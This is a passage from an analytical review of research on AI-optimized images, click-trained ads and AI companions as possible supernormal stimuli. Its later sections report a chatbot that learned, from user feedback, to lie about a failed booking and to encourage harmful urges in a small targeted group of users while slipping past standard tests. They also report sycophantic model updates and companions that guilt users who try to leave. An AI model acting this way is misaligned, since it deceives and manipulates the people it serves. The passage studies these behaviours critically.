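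Prediction errors limit both methods, as they limit ranked and generative feeds. Consistent with this, Gu and colleagues found that the optimized images raised brain activity more in people whose responses the model predicted better.

### The TRIBE v2 result

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports a much larger advantage, though the study did not scan anyone. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain from video, sound and text. Bladon and Bent searched for still images that would maximize its predictions for seven visual areas.

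They began with random noise and took 3,000 steps of gradient ascent on

*A*(target) − *A*(rest) − 0.001 · ‖*S*‖².

Here *A*(target) is the average predicted activity in the chosen area and *A*(rest) is the average everywhere else. Subtracting *A*(rest) favours images that excite the chosen area in particular. *S* is the list of numbers that describes the image as a sum of waves, so the last term discourages extreme patterns, especially fine texture. The researchers repeated the process five times for each area and kept the image with the highest predicted activity in that area.

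The images optimized for the fusiform face area contained recognizable eyes, noses and mouths. The model's predictions for the best of these images and three comparison images follow.

| Image | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The predicted value for the optimized image is about four times the value for the photograph of a real face. But the scale measures approximate standard deviations from average activity, so zero does not mean no activity. Using the noise images as the baseline instead gives a ratio of about 3.6. The prediction for the optimized image is only about a third of a standard deviation above average, a smaller effect than the ratios may suggest.

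The comparison also used only one photograph, which Bladon and Bent converted to grey and repeated for 64 frames because TRIBE v2 expects video. They didn't search for the photograph or video clip with the highest predicted response, so the comparison tested the model with one natural example, not with the best item from an inventory.

Bladon and Bent call their images "adversarial super-stimuli". An adversarial input exploits peculiarities of a model and often affects a person much less than it affects the model. Some of their results show this. When they allowed colour, the predicted activity barely changed, at 0.343, but the image gained a pink and teal tint and a fine texture that the model responded to in addition to the face. The image that looked most like a face did not have the highest predicted activity, so an optimizer that kept only the top-scoring image would have discarded it.

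The highest prediction, 0.49, was for the motion area, even though every image was still. The images had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Motion areas in real brains do respond to photographs that imply movement, so the model may have learned something true about the brain. But the researchers say they would need to optimize moving images to distinguish a response to motion from a response to cues that suggest it.

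They leave testing the images on people to future work. A person's face area would probably respond to the optimized face, since Shinkle and Lescroart's images, made in a similar way, excited real brain areas. But a fourfold advantage over the best photographs would be surprising, given the ties between optimized images and photographs in the other scanning studies.

### Attractive faces and memorable pictures

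An image can excite a face area in the brain without showing a face that the viewer likes. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect some of that preference. Kaiser and Nyga (2020), in *Tracking cortical representations of facial attractiveness using time-resolved representational similarity analysis*, showed people 100 photographs of faces and had them rate each one. Within 150 to 200 milliseconds, the EEG contained information related to that person's own ratings. Age, sex and the features that a face-processing network extracted could not account for this relationship.

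Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2020) made an early attempt to steer an image generator with brain signals, targeting categories such as old or young people, a simpler goal than attractiveness. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, participants concentrated on a category while looking at generated faces. A computer used their EEG responses to infer the category and generate a matching face.

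Michiel Spapé and his colleagues then did the same for attractiveness. According to the University of Helsinki's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder*, they showed 30 volunteers hundreds of generated portraits. The volunteers only had to pay attention to the faces they found attractive, which Spapé compares to swiping right on Tinder without moving a finger. The software used each person's brain responses to generate new portraits that the person should find attractive. In a blind test against control faces, the new portraits matched the volunteers' preferences more than 80% of the time.

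This shows that a generator can learn one person's taste in faces from responses the person doesn't have to report. The controls were other generated faces, so the experiment doesn't show that its faces were more attractive than the most attractive real people, or than the best portrait a system could have picked from a large collection. It therefore passes neither the natural test nor the inventory test. A dating app could also learn much of the same information from ordinary swipes, without electrodes.

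*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system that uses EEG responses to guide an image generator. Most of the optimization experiments replaced the person with a model that predicted EEG responses. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real EEG recordings. This is fairly good, since noise in the recordings limited the achievable correlation to roughly 0.39, but it leaves most of the variation in any one recording unexplained. The system usually tried to reproduce the response to a particular target image rather than produce the strongest possible response. In the experiments with people, one task used EEG to find an image that the participant had in mind. Another tried to influence emotions but relied on participants' own ratings instead of their EEG.

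Memorability is easier to verify, because an experimenter can test whether people recognize an image later. In *GANalyze* (2019), Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues used a network that predicts how memorable a picture is to find a change to an image generator's inputs that raises the predicted score. Applying more of this change turned one picture of a dog into a series with increasingly high scores, often by making the dog larger and more central. People were more likely to remember the versions with higher scores. The researchers applied the same method to beauty and emotional tone, but their main behavioural experiment was on memory. They compared generated images with each other, not with the most memorable photographs, so the result shows that the predictor can steer a generator toward images people remember better, but not whether they can surpass those photographs.

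Developers of image generators have collected much more data on which images people prefer. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Wallace and colleagues trained the generator Stable Diffusion XL on hundreds of thousands of pairs of images in which someone had chosen the better one. On one standard set of prompts, people preferred the trained model's images to the original's about 70% of the time. This effect on choice is probably more relevant to feeds than brain scans are. But the comparison was only with the generator's own earlier output, and choosing the better of two images doesn't show that someone wants to keep seeing more.

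None of the brain experiments let the subjects decide how long to look. Gu and colleagues showed each image for two seconds and told participants to keep their eyes on a central dot and press a button when an image repeated, to make sure they were paying attention. Ponce and colleagues showed monkeys each picture for a tenth of a second and gave them drops of water or juice for keeping their gaze on it. As the sessions went on, the monkeys lost motivation and the researchers had to reward them after fewer pictures, even though the evolved images excited the recorded neurons more and more.

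## Advertisements and writing trained on people's choices

The volunteers in the brain experiments had to look at every picture, but people can ignore online advertisements, and nearly all do. The few who click give the platform a record of their choices in ordinary life. Advertising is therefore where companies have published the most about training generators on people's behaviour. Their usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click.

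### Meta's click-trained ad text

Meta's Text Generation tool uses a language model to suggest variations on an advertiser's text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta retrained this model on clicks. The earlier model had learned by imitating examples of rewritten ads. Contractors or a larger language model had produced these by following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". The retraining had three steps:

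1. The researchers collected old ads for which advertisers had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. They paired the texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred.
2. They trained a reward model to give the preferred text in each pair a higher score. They also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.
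3. They used these scores for reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model. They added a penalty for length because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The live test ran for ten weeks, from February to April 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either the click-trained model or the imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was 6.7% higher for advertisers with the click-trained model, or roughly 33 clicks per thousand views instead of 31. The estimate is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%.

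In both groups, people wrote the original texts and decided which of their AI tool's suggestions to use. The experiment therefore compares two AI models, each working with a human editor, and doesn't test AI text against the best ad a person could have written.

The 6.7% could also understate or overstate how much the writing improved. It covers all the ads the advertisers created to prompt a response such as a click or purchase, including those where they ignored the suggestions. If only half of the views went to text from the tool, that text would have needed to improve by about 13% to produce this average. But advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations without creating more ads. Meta's delivery system therefore had more versions to choose from, and part of the gain may have come from its choices rather than from better writing.

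Meta had done only one round of this training, using reactions to texts that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with results from AI-written ads, so that the model could discover new formats. They also acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. *RELATE* (2026) describes a more recent ad-text system whose reward includes the conversion rate and the quality and diversity of the texts.

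### Ad images trained on clicks

Researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com have published several similar studies on product images. In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a suitable background for a product. An image generator then created that background around a photograph of the product. The reward model, trained on pairs of images of the same product, picked the image with more clicks 58.6% of the time.

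Even with this weak signal, five rounds of ordinary preference training reduced the share of backgrounds that advertising professionals considered suitable for the product from 84% to 60%. A model might learn, for example, that sporty scenes attract clicks on running shoes and then use such a scene to advertise a face cream. When the researchers also trained the model to tell matching from mismatched products, the share fell only to 80%.

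In a week-long live test, images from this improved method had a click rate 7.4% higher than images from the same model before click training. In a separate A/B test, adding the generated images raised the click rate by 2%. The A/B test is probably closer to an inventory test, because it compared adding the generated images with whatever the shop would otherwise have shown.

In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each product's viewers into as many as five groups with similar tastes and generated a different image for each group. The click rate was 1.54%, compared with 1.46% for their model before click training and 1.51% for Chen and colleagues' method, which ignores groups. Tailoring images to groups therefore seems to help, but in this test the click rate was only about 2% higher than with the earlier method.

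Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, edited existing ads instead of generating new ones, and did not use a reward model. Their system suggested edits, an image model made them, and the shop showed the results to customers. The researchers then closed the loop fully by training the system on 68,704 pairs of suggestions, in which one suggestion had led to more clicks than the other.

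In a week-long test with about 20 million views, ads edited by the click-trained system had a click rate 6.86% higher than the originals. Suggestions from Gemini, a general-purpose Google model with no click training, raised the click rate by 5.52%, so most of the gain was available without data on customers' reactions. But the click-trained system used a fairly small language model, so training may have improved its results by more than the difference between the two figures.

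Gemini also did no better than chance at predicting which of two images would get more clicks. It could still improve ads, perhaps because many of them had obvious faults. Zhang and colleagues' examples of successful edits have cleaner layouts, clearer views of the product and more focused text, all of which a competent designer might have recommended.

The three studies all tested Chen and colleagues' method, but against different baselines:

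| Study | Comparison | Gain in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same model before click training | 7.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Another model before click training | 3.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The shop's existing ads | 0.2% |

The tests used different products, and the last one adapted the method to editing, so the baseline may not explain the whole decline. But a method that improves a generator by 7.4% may produce ads hardly better than those a company already has.

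### AI-made ads against human-made ads

Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura compared AI images with a professional designer's in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Their system, which they describe in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, uses two predictive networks to find images that should perform well and suit the brand, and it learns from live tests. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the association that published the study, their system's images had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for the designer's images and 0.78% for images from an AI system optimized only for aesthetics.

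The AI images' 51% lead over a professional designer is a difference in average click rates. The designer's results had a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. If this describes the variation between images and they follow a bell curve, the best of four images by the designer would have an expected click rate of 0.97%, about the same as the AI average. Choosing the best AI image too would restore the lead. A fair creator test would also have to give the designer the results of the live tests.

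Eighteen months later, the company ran the AI images again, without retraining the system, against its current human-designed campaign. The AI images had a click rate of 3.38% and the human-designed campaign 3.24%, a relative lead of only 4%. INFORMS presents this as evidence that what the system learned was durable. But most of the original advantage had gone, whether because the new human campaign was better or because people click more readily on any picture in the booking season.

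A much broader comparison found no average advantage for AI-generated images. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, analysed ads from 2023 on Taboola, a platform that places advertising on news sites. Their sample was 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers who had launched ads with both AI-generated and human-made images for the same campaign on the same day. When they pooled all the views, the AI images had a click rate of 0.76% and the human-made images 0.65%. The difference disappeared when they compared ads only within the same campaign and launch date. AI images had apparently received more of their views in campaigns that attracted more clicks anyway.

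Research summarized by NYU Stern is more favourable to AI. Ads created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but using AI to modify the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. This seems to conflict with the gains from editing at JD.com, but the experts' designs may have had fewer faults to correct than the average shop image.

### When people recognize the AI

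In the Taboola study, AI images that people thought looked human-made got significantly more clicks than human-made images, while those that looked AI-generated had no advantage. People rated more than 45% of the AI images as definitely or probably human-made.

People took intense colours as a sign of AI, and AI images did tend to be more colourful. They associated large faces with human-made ads, although the AI images had larger faces. Animals' responses might be expected to keep rising with colour saturation, but here more saturation could make viewers suspicious. The larger faces seem not to have done so. This fits the cuckoo model, in which an exaggerated signal works only until the receiver learns to recognize it. But images that look AI-generated may also have other flaws, so suspicion may not be what reduced the clicks.

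*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, December 2025) reports two experiments with human participants. In the first, 400 people chose among four short texts advertising an imaginary phone, written to suit particular personality traits. AI texts received 51.1% of the choices and human texts 48.9%, practically a tie.

The second experiment used complete ads with pictures. Each of 800 people saw one AI-made and one human-made ad for the phone, side by side and in random order, and chose the one they preferred. Both ads used the same principle of persuasion. After the participants had explained their choice, the researchers asked them which ad they thought was AI-generated.

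| Principle | Chose the AI ad | Correctly identified the AI ad |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as expert endorsement | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Consensus, or popularity with other people | 62.5% | 75.5% |
| Cognition, or rational argument | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Scarcity, such as a limited-time offer | 51.5% | 31.0% |
| All four | 59.1% | 58.4% |

Overall, the AI ads won 59.1% to 40.9%. Although many people took part, they judged only four pairs of ads, so the result is less general than it looks. It is also partly due to selection, because one of the researchers picked each AI ad from the output of three language models.

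The AI ad that used scarcity had no statistically significant advantage. Meguellati and colleagues think an appeal such as "act now" reminds people that someone is trying to sell them something, so they resist it however well the ad is made. Scarcity probably puts more pressure on the viewer than the other three principles do, and better execution did not seem to make that pressure more effective.

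Participants who recognized the AI ad were much less likely to have chosen it. Of those who identified it correctly, 50.3% had chosen it, compared with 71.5% of those who did not. The group that recognized it was almost evenly split, with 235 choosing the AI ad and 232 the human one. Meguellati and colleagues say that AI ads still outperformed human ones even when people recognized them, but they compare the 50.3% with the human ads' 40.9% share among all participants.

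Recognizing the AI ads may not have caused the drop of 21.2 percentage points, since people answered the question about AI after choosing. Some may have assumed that AI made the ad they liked less. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* cites a study by Porter and Machery in which readers often assumed that the poems they preferred were written by humans. The table also gives little support to the idea that recognition decides which ad people choose. The AI ad for consensus was the easiest to identify and still won comfortably, while the one for scarcity was the hardest to identify and only tied.

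A field test that told viewers AI had been used gives stronger evidence of a penalty. According to NYU Stern's summary, disclosure reduced the click rate by 31.5%. If people react this way to generated videos, labels could cancel a modest gain from optimization. The penalty might be smaller in a feed where everything is AI-generated, because viewers would know that when they opened it and the label wouldn't distinguish one clip from another.

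Choosing an ad in a survey is also different from clicking on one. In the field experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people's ratings of how likely they were to click on an ad did not predict its click rate. Ads made with AI help performed no better overall than ads made without it, although better text increased clicks by about 1%.

### The kitsch argument

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller offer an explanation for why people like AI-generated writing. They describe kitsch as something that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. It evokes emotions that nearly everyone shares, presents them competently and conventionally, and adds little to what people already feel about the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, appeals to people because it reminds them of a happy time in Paris.

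They argue that preference training adds to language models' existing bias towards conventional writing, because it rewards responses that people are likely to enjoy. People usually judge a response soon after reading it, so the training favours writing that pleases immediately over writing that is puzzling at first and more rewarding later.

To test whether readers notice, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a fiction competition. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarize each story's premise and write a new story from that summary alone. Then 101 people read pairs of stories without knowing where they came from. In 67% of the ratings, readers enjoyed the AI story more.

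Whether readers found the AI story kitschier depended on how they defined kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged judged the AI story kitschier in 85.1% of their ratings, and those who defined it as easy to take in did so in 70.6%. Both definitions come from academic work on kitsch. Readers who used the word to mean bad art judged the AI story kitschier in only 31.8% of their ratings. Readers who defined kitsch as easy to take in usually enjoyed it. They had an 80% chance of preferring the AI story when they judged it kitschier, compared with 52% when they judged the human story kitschier.

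Porter and Machery's study of poems fits this explanation. Readers preferred poems by an early version of ChatGPT to human ones because the AI poems were more straightforward and accessible. But people have rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions above doctors' for quality and empathy, and it would be odd to call ChatGPT's answers kitsch, since a patient, clearly written reply may simply be better than a hurried one.

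None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training, which would require comparing the same model's stories before and after it. They also don't pass the inventory test, because a competition jury had chosen the human stories, presumably for literary merit, whereas a ranking system would look for the stories that readers enjoy most. It would be harder for GPT-4o to beat popular romance or crime fiction than to beat prize-winning stories about grief.

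Kitsch also differs from a supernormal stimulus because it succeeds by being typical, not by exaggerating a few features of the natural object as the red rod did. Some kitsch does both, such as a toy animal with enormous eyes. To find out whether AI stories do both, researchers could write increasingly sentimental versions of the same story and see where readers' enjoyment peaks.

### Better copy or stronger stimuli?

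Most of these gains look like ordinary improvements in copywriting and design. Meta's 6.7% is about what three extra negative words would have added to an Upworthy headline, according to the estimate from that site's tests. The largest leads are over averages or single designers, and they often shrink to a few per cent or nothing when the comparison is with matched human ads or a company's existing images. Where the studies describe what improved, it is usually clarity, polish or the match between words and picture. Intense colour and urgent appeals, the features that look most like exaggeration, were among those that helped AI ads least.

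Results from advertising may still understate what a generator could do in a feed. An ad has to sell a particular product, and the advertiser or a professional usually removes anything too strange before the public sees it. JD.com's reviewers did this in the live tests, so if click training had produced a bizarre but irresistible image, customers would probably never have seen it. A video in a feed doesn't have to sell a product, so it can be much stranger. But an ad can succeed with a single click, while a feed needs people to keep watching and come back the next day, which none of these experiments measured.

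## AI companions that adapt to one person

An AI companion is a chatbot built for an ongoing relationship, as a friend, a romantic partner or someone to confide in. Companions depend on people coming back, and researchers have followed users for weeks at a time. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts the number of active users at 28 million for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika, two of the best-known services.

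A ranked feed might find a good video about exam nerves for a student who has just failed chemistry, but the person in the video can't ask which question went wrong, as an AI companion can. The companion can also bring up the resit two weeks later, or drop the subject if the student seems upset. Its language model takes the conversation so far as input, so almost every reply is new and could not have been in a ranked feed's inventory.

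For someone who wants an answer, a companion passes the inventory test almost automatically. The natural test is much harder to pass, because the companion is compared with human friends, who also answer, remember and know when to change the subject.

An AI companion adapts to one person during a conversation only because its input includes that person's earlier messages and perhaps notes from previous sessions. Developers can also train the model on many users' reactions, but everyone usually then gets the same new model.

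### The claim that companions exaggerate social cues

Mishra (2025) extends Barrett's argument to chatbots in *Irresistible by Design*. He calls them perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created because they amplify the most appealing parts of human contact, such as unconditional positive regard.

De Freitas makes a more detailed case from attachment theory, which holds that people under stress seek out figures they see as reliable. He compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features, and argues that only AI companions have all seven. People fall short because they are not always available and sometimes judge. He therefore calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) similarly links constant, non-judgmental availability to "super-secure base behavior", which appeals to people anxious about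 their relationships.

Some users' accounts are consistent with this. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman felt cared for because her companion would suddenly mention a small detail she had told it days earlier. Another turned to hers more often because she could count on it to agree with her.

Developers can easily exaggerate availability and agreement, since a chatbot can reply at any hour and be trained to approve of almost anything. But the appeal of these features doesn't show that people respond more strongly as the features are exaggerated. A companion may be popular at three in the morning simply because everyone else is asleep, and approval may soon have little effect if it never varies.

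De Freitas also thinks companions exploit people's urge to look after others, much as a cuckoo chick's calls exploit its foster parents. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when someone tried to leave. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such messages significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. In the interviews, a woman who had decided to delete her app after an exam said the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything".

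Committed users can become strongly attached to an AI companion. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. These users had chosen Replika and stayed with it, so we can't infer from their answers how the average person would respond. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships.

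### Five levels of warmth

The closest equivalent to Ross-Smith's experiment with rods of different widths is a trial that varied a chatbot's warmth in steps. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers altered these numbers at one layer:

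*h*′ = *h* + *λv*.

Here *h* is the original list and *h*′ is the altered one. The steering vector *v* is a second list of the same length, and *λ* sets how much of it to add. The researchers found *v* using about 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

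When *λ* is 0, the model behaves as usual. With positive values it jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user. With negative values it becomes formal and impersonal. Using a prompt to set these styles would have let participants undo the treatment by asking the model to change its tone. In simulated tests, such requests shifted prompted models by about four points on a ten-point scale and strongly steered ones by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily warmer as *λ* rose, but not noticeably less coherent.

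For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each a *λ* of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half discussed government policy. Half had a model that remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions.

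The moderately warm model (*λ* = 0.5) was the most appealing and produced the strongest attachment. The warmest model (*λ* = 1) scored lower on both measures. The table compares the warm models (0.5 and 1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Average difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
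| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

These figures compare warm models with deliberately cold ones, so the advantage over an ordinary chatbot was probably smaller.

The response to warmth peaks within the range studied, so warmth behaves more like the width of a rod than the loudness of a sound. With only five levels tested, the peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that claims of feelings and experiences become off-putting when they exceed what people expect from a machine. If so, very strong warmth exposes the imitation, as the most exaggerated signals do in the cuckoo model.

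Ordinary training may already have brought chatbots close to the peak, at least for this mixture of qualities. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily warmer. The median model from 2025 matched a *λ* of about 0.28.

A different mixture of traits might have a higher peak. The steering vector changed humour, self-disclosure and claims of experience together, and it also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a *λ* of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. A developer could try to keep the humour without the flattery, but we can't predict from this trial how people would respond.

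### Liking fades and attachment grows

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. The rise in the cold models' ratings therefore accounted for just over half of the narrowing.

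Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer models, while their feelings of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting increasing without a matching increase in liking. The evidence for wanting is less direct, because it rests mainly on one question about sadness. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access to the AI.

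The researchers also measured behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. This took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% accepted. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as in the second trial, which had only a single session, implying that roughly 28% accepted there. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. People were also not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm models than to the cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest. Of those who did, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at other levels of warmth.

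Kirk and colleagues then checked whether each person's liking for the AI and sadness about the conversations ending had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose while sadness fell for 13.8%. For the remaining 23.0%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers consider a sign of dependency.

That is fewer people than chance would predict. Sadness rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two were unrelated. For most people, liking and wanting moved together. The classification also counts even a tiny rise or fall. Warm models did increase the share of people with the dependency pattern, by about one person in 23 compared with cold models. The increase was one in 11 when comparing people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model to those who discussed policy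 with a cold one.

The warm models improved people's mood during conversations, but less so as the weeks passed. After a month, they had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. Participants who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

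The researchers paid participants and told them when to talk, so the trial could not measure whether people would choose to come back, how long they would stay or what they would give up to do so. It also had no group that talked to a human, so it shows how people respond to different amounts of warmth from an AI, but not whether they respond more strongly to an AI than to a person.

### What memory added

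Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the AI, though they did notice it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose model had memory gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Memory also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points). Kirk and colleagues think warmth may create an illusion of personalization that real memory adds little to, since participants thought the warm models were more personalized even when they had no memory.

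This result is evidence against a simple version of the claim that companions are powerful because they know the user. But the AI received only summaries of past conversations. It did not learn which replies had kept the user talking, and its level of warmth never changed.

Adjusting the warmth to each person could matter more. Suppose the appeal a person loses is the square of the distance between *λ* and their favourite level, and favourites vary around an average of *m* with a standard deviation of *σ*. If everyone gets the same *λ*, the average loss is

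(*λ* − *m*)² + *σ*².

The best common level, *λ* = *m*, removes the first term. A companion that found each person's favourite level would also remove the second. If *m* and *σ* were both 0.5, moving everyone from 0 to the best common level would gain 0.25, and adjusting the level for each person would gain another 0.25. The size of *σ* is unknown, but people in different countries seem to want different things from a chatbot.

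### Chatbots trained for engagement

Some companies have trained chatbots to hold people's attention. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues reported a method from Chai, a companion app. A reward model scored several possible replies by how likely they were to keep the user talking, and the app rejected the low-scoring ones. In live tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The method only selects among replies, but the model has just written those replies for this user.

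*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a much longer effort at Meta, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team started with Llama 3.1 and produced 15 versions. For each one, they collected recent conversations, had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, trained reward models on those choices and used the reward models to train the chatbot. They tested eight versions on the public for a week each.

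Meta measured breadth by how regularly people used the characters during the week, and depth by how much those who used them engaged. Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Training on conversations with the latest model instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

These gains are larger than most of those from advertising, but some came from fixing faults. Over the 15 versions, the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused fell from over 20% to under 5%. Replies also became less preachy and more positive. Allowing the characters to send pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and letting them choose when to send one contributed to a further 2.1% rise. All these comparisons were with Meta's own earlier chatbots.

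The twelfth version of the chatbot failed. Meta's reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual, but depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The new version also used too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot into giving replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they trained later versions more cautiously.

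Meta decided against using people's reactions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups could learn to flatter. Meta used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted replies only to help choose training examples.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and endorsing their anger or delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Small live tests had suggested that people liked the new model, although some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off.

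The episode shows that training a widely used chatbot partly on approval can make it more flattering, and that a short test can miss the problem. It doesn't show that flattery is irresistible. Many users found the flattery ridiculous, as they might if the update had made GPT-4o warmer than they found most appealing.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block future releases. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts that found sadness and longing after the switch to GPT-5, especially among people who had described the chatbot as an attachment figure. Replika users had reacted more strongly when their app removed erotic roleplay. The GPT-4o users missed a model that OpenAI had already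 made less flattering, so attachment evidently did not require extreme sycophancy.

### Learning whom to manipulate

A model trained on everyone's ratings can learn to recognize different kinds of people and treat them differently, even though no single user gives enough thumbs-ups to train a model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

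The researchers started with a small Llama model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, then collected new conversations. In one scenario, the chatbot could not book a ticket because of an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged those urges. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

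The researchers then made only some of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent it. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations, the chatbot in the booking scenario stopped lying but learned to talk people out of travelling.

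Williams and colleagues had instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment is not evidence that real people would. In the original setup, the susceptible users' descriptions also implied that they were gullible or over-dependent, although the chatbot still targeted them when the researchers removed this hint. The simulations do show that training on a whole population can produce behaviour tailored to a small part of it. A ranking system can also send harmful material to the people most likely to respond to it, but only if somebody has already made that material, whereas the chatbot wrote its own.

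The reward in these simulations was approval within one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to reward results over up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. Training a companion to get someone to return next month is harder, because the developer has to work out which of hundreds of replies brought the person back.

### The replies and the rest of the app

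High use of a companion app is weak evidence that its replies are compelling, because these apps also encourage use in ways that have little to do with conversation. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined five popular apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). They recorded themselves signing up, exploring each app, paying for a subscription and cancelling it, then noted every feature that might manipulate or mislead a user.

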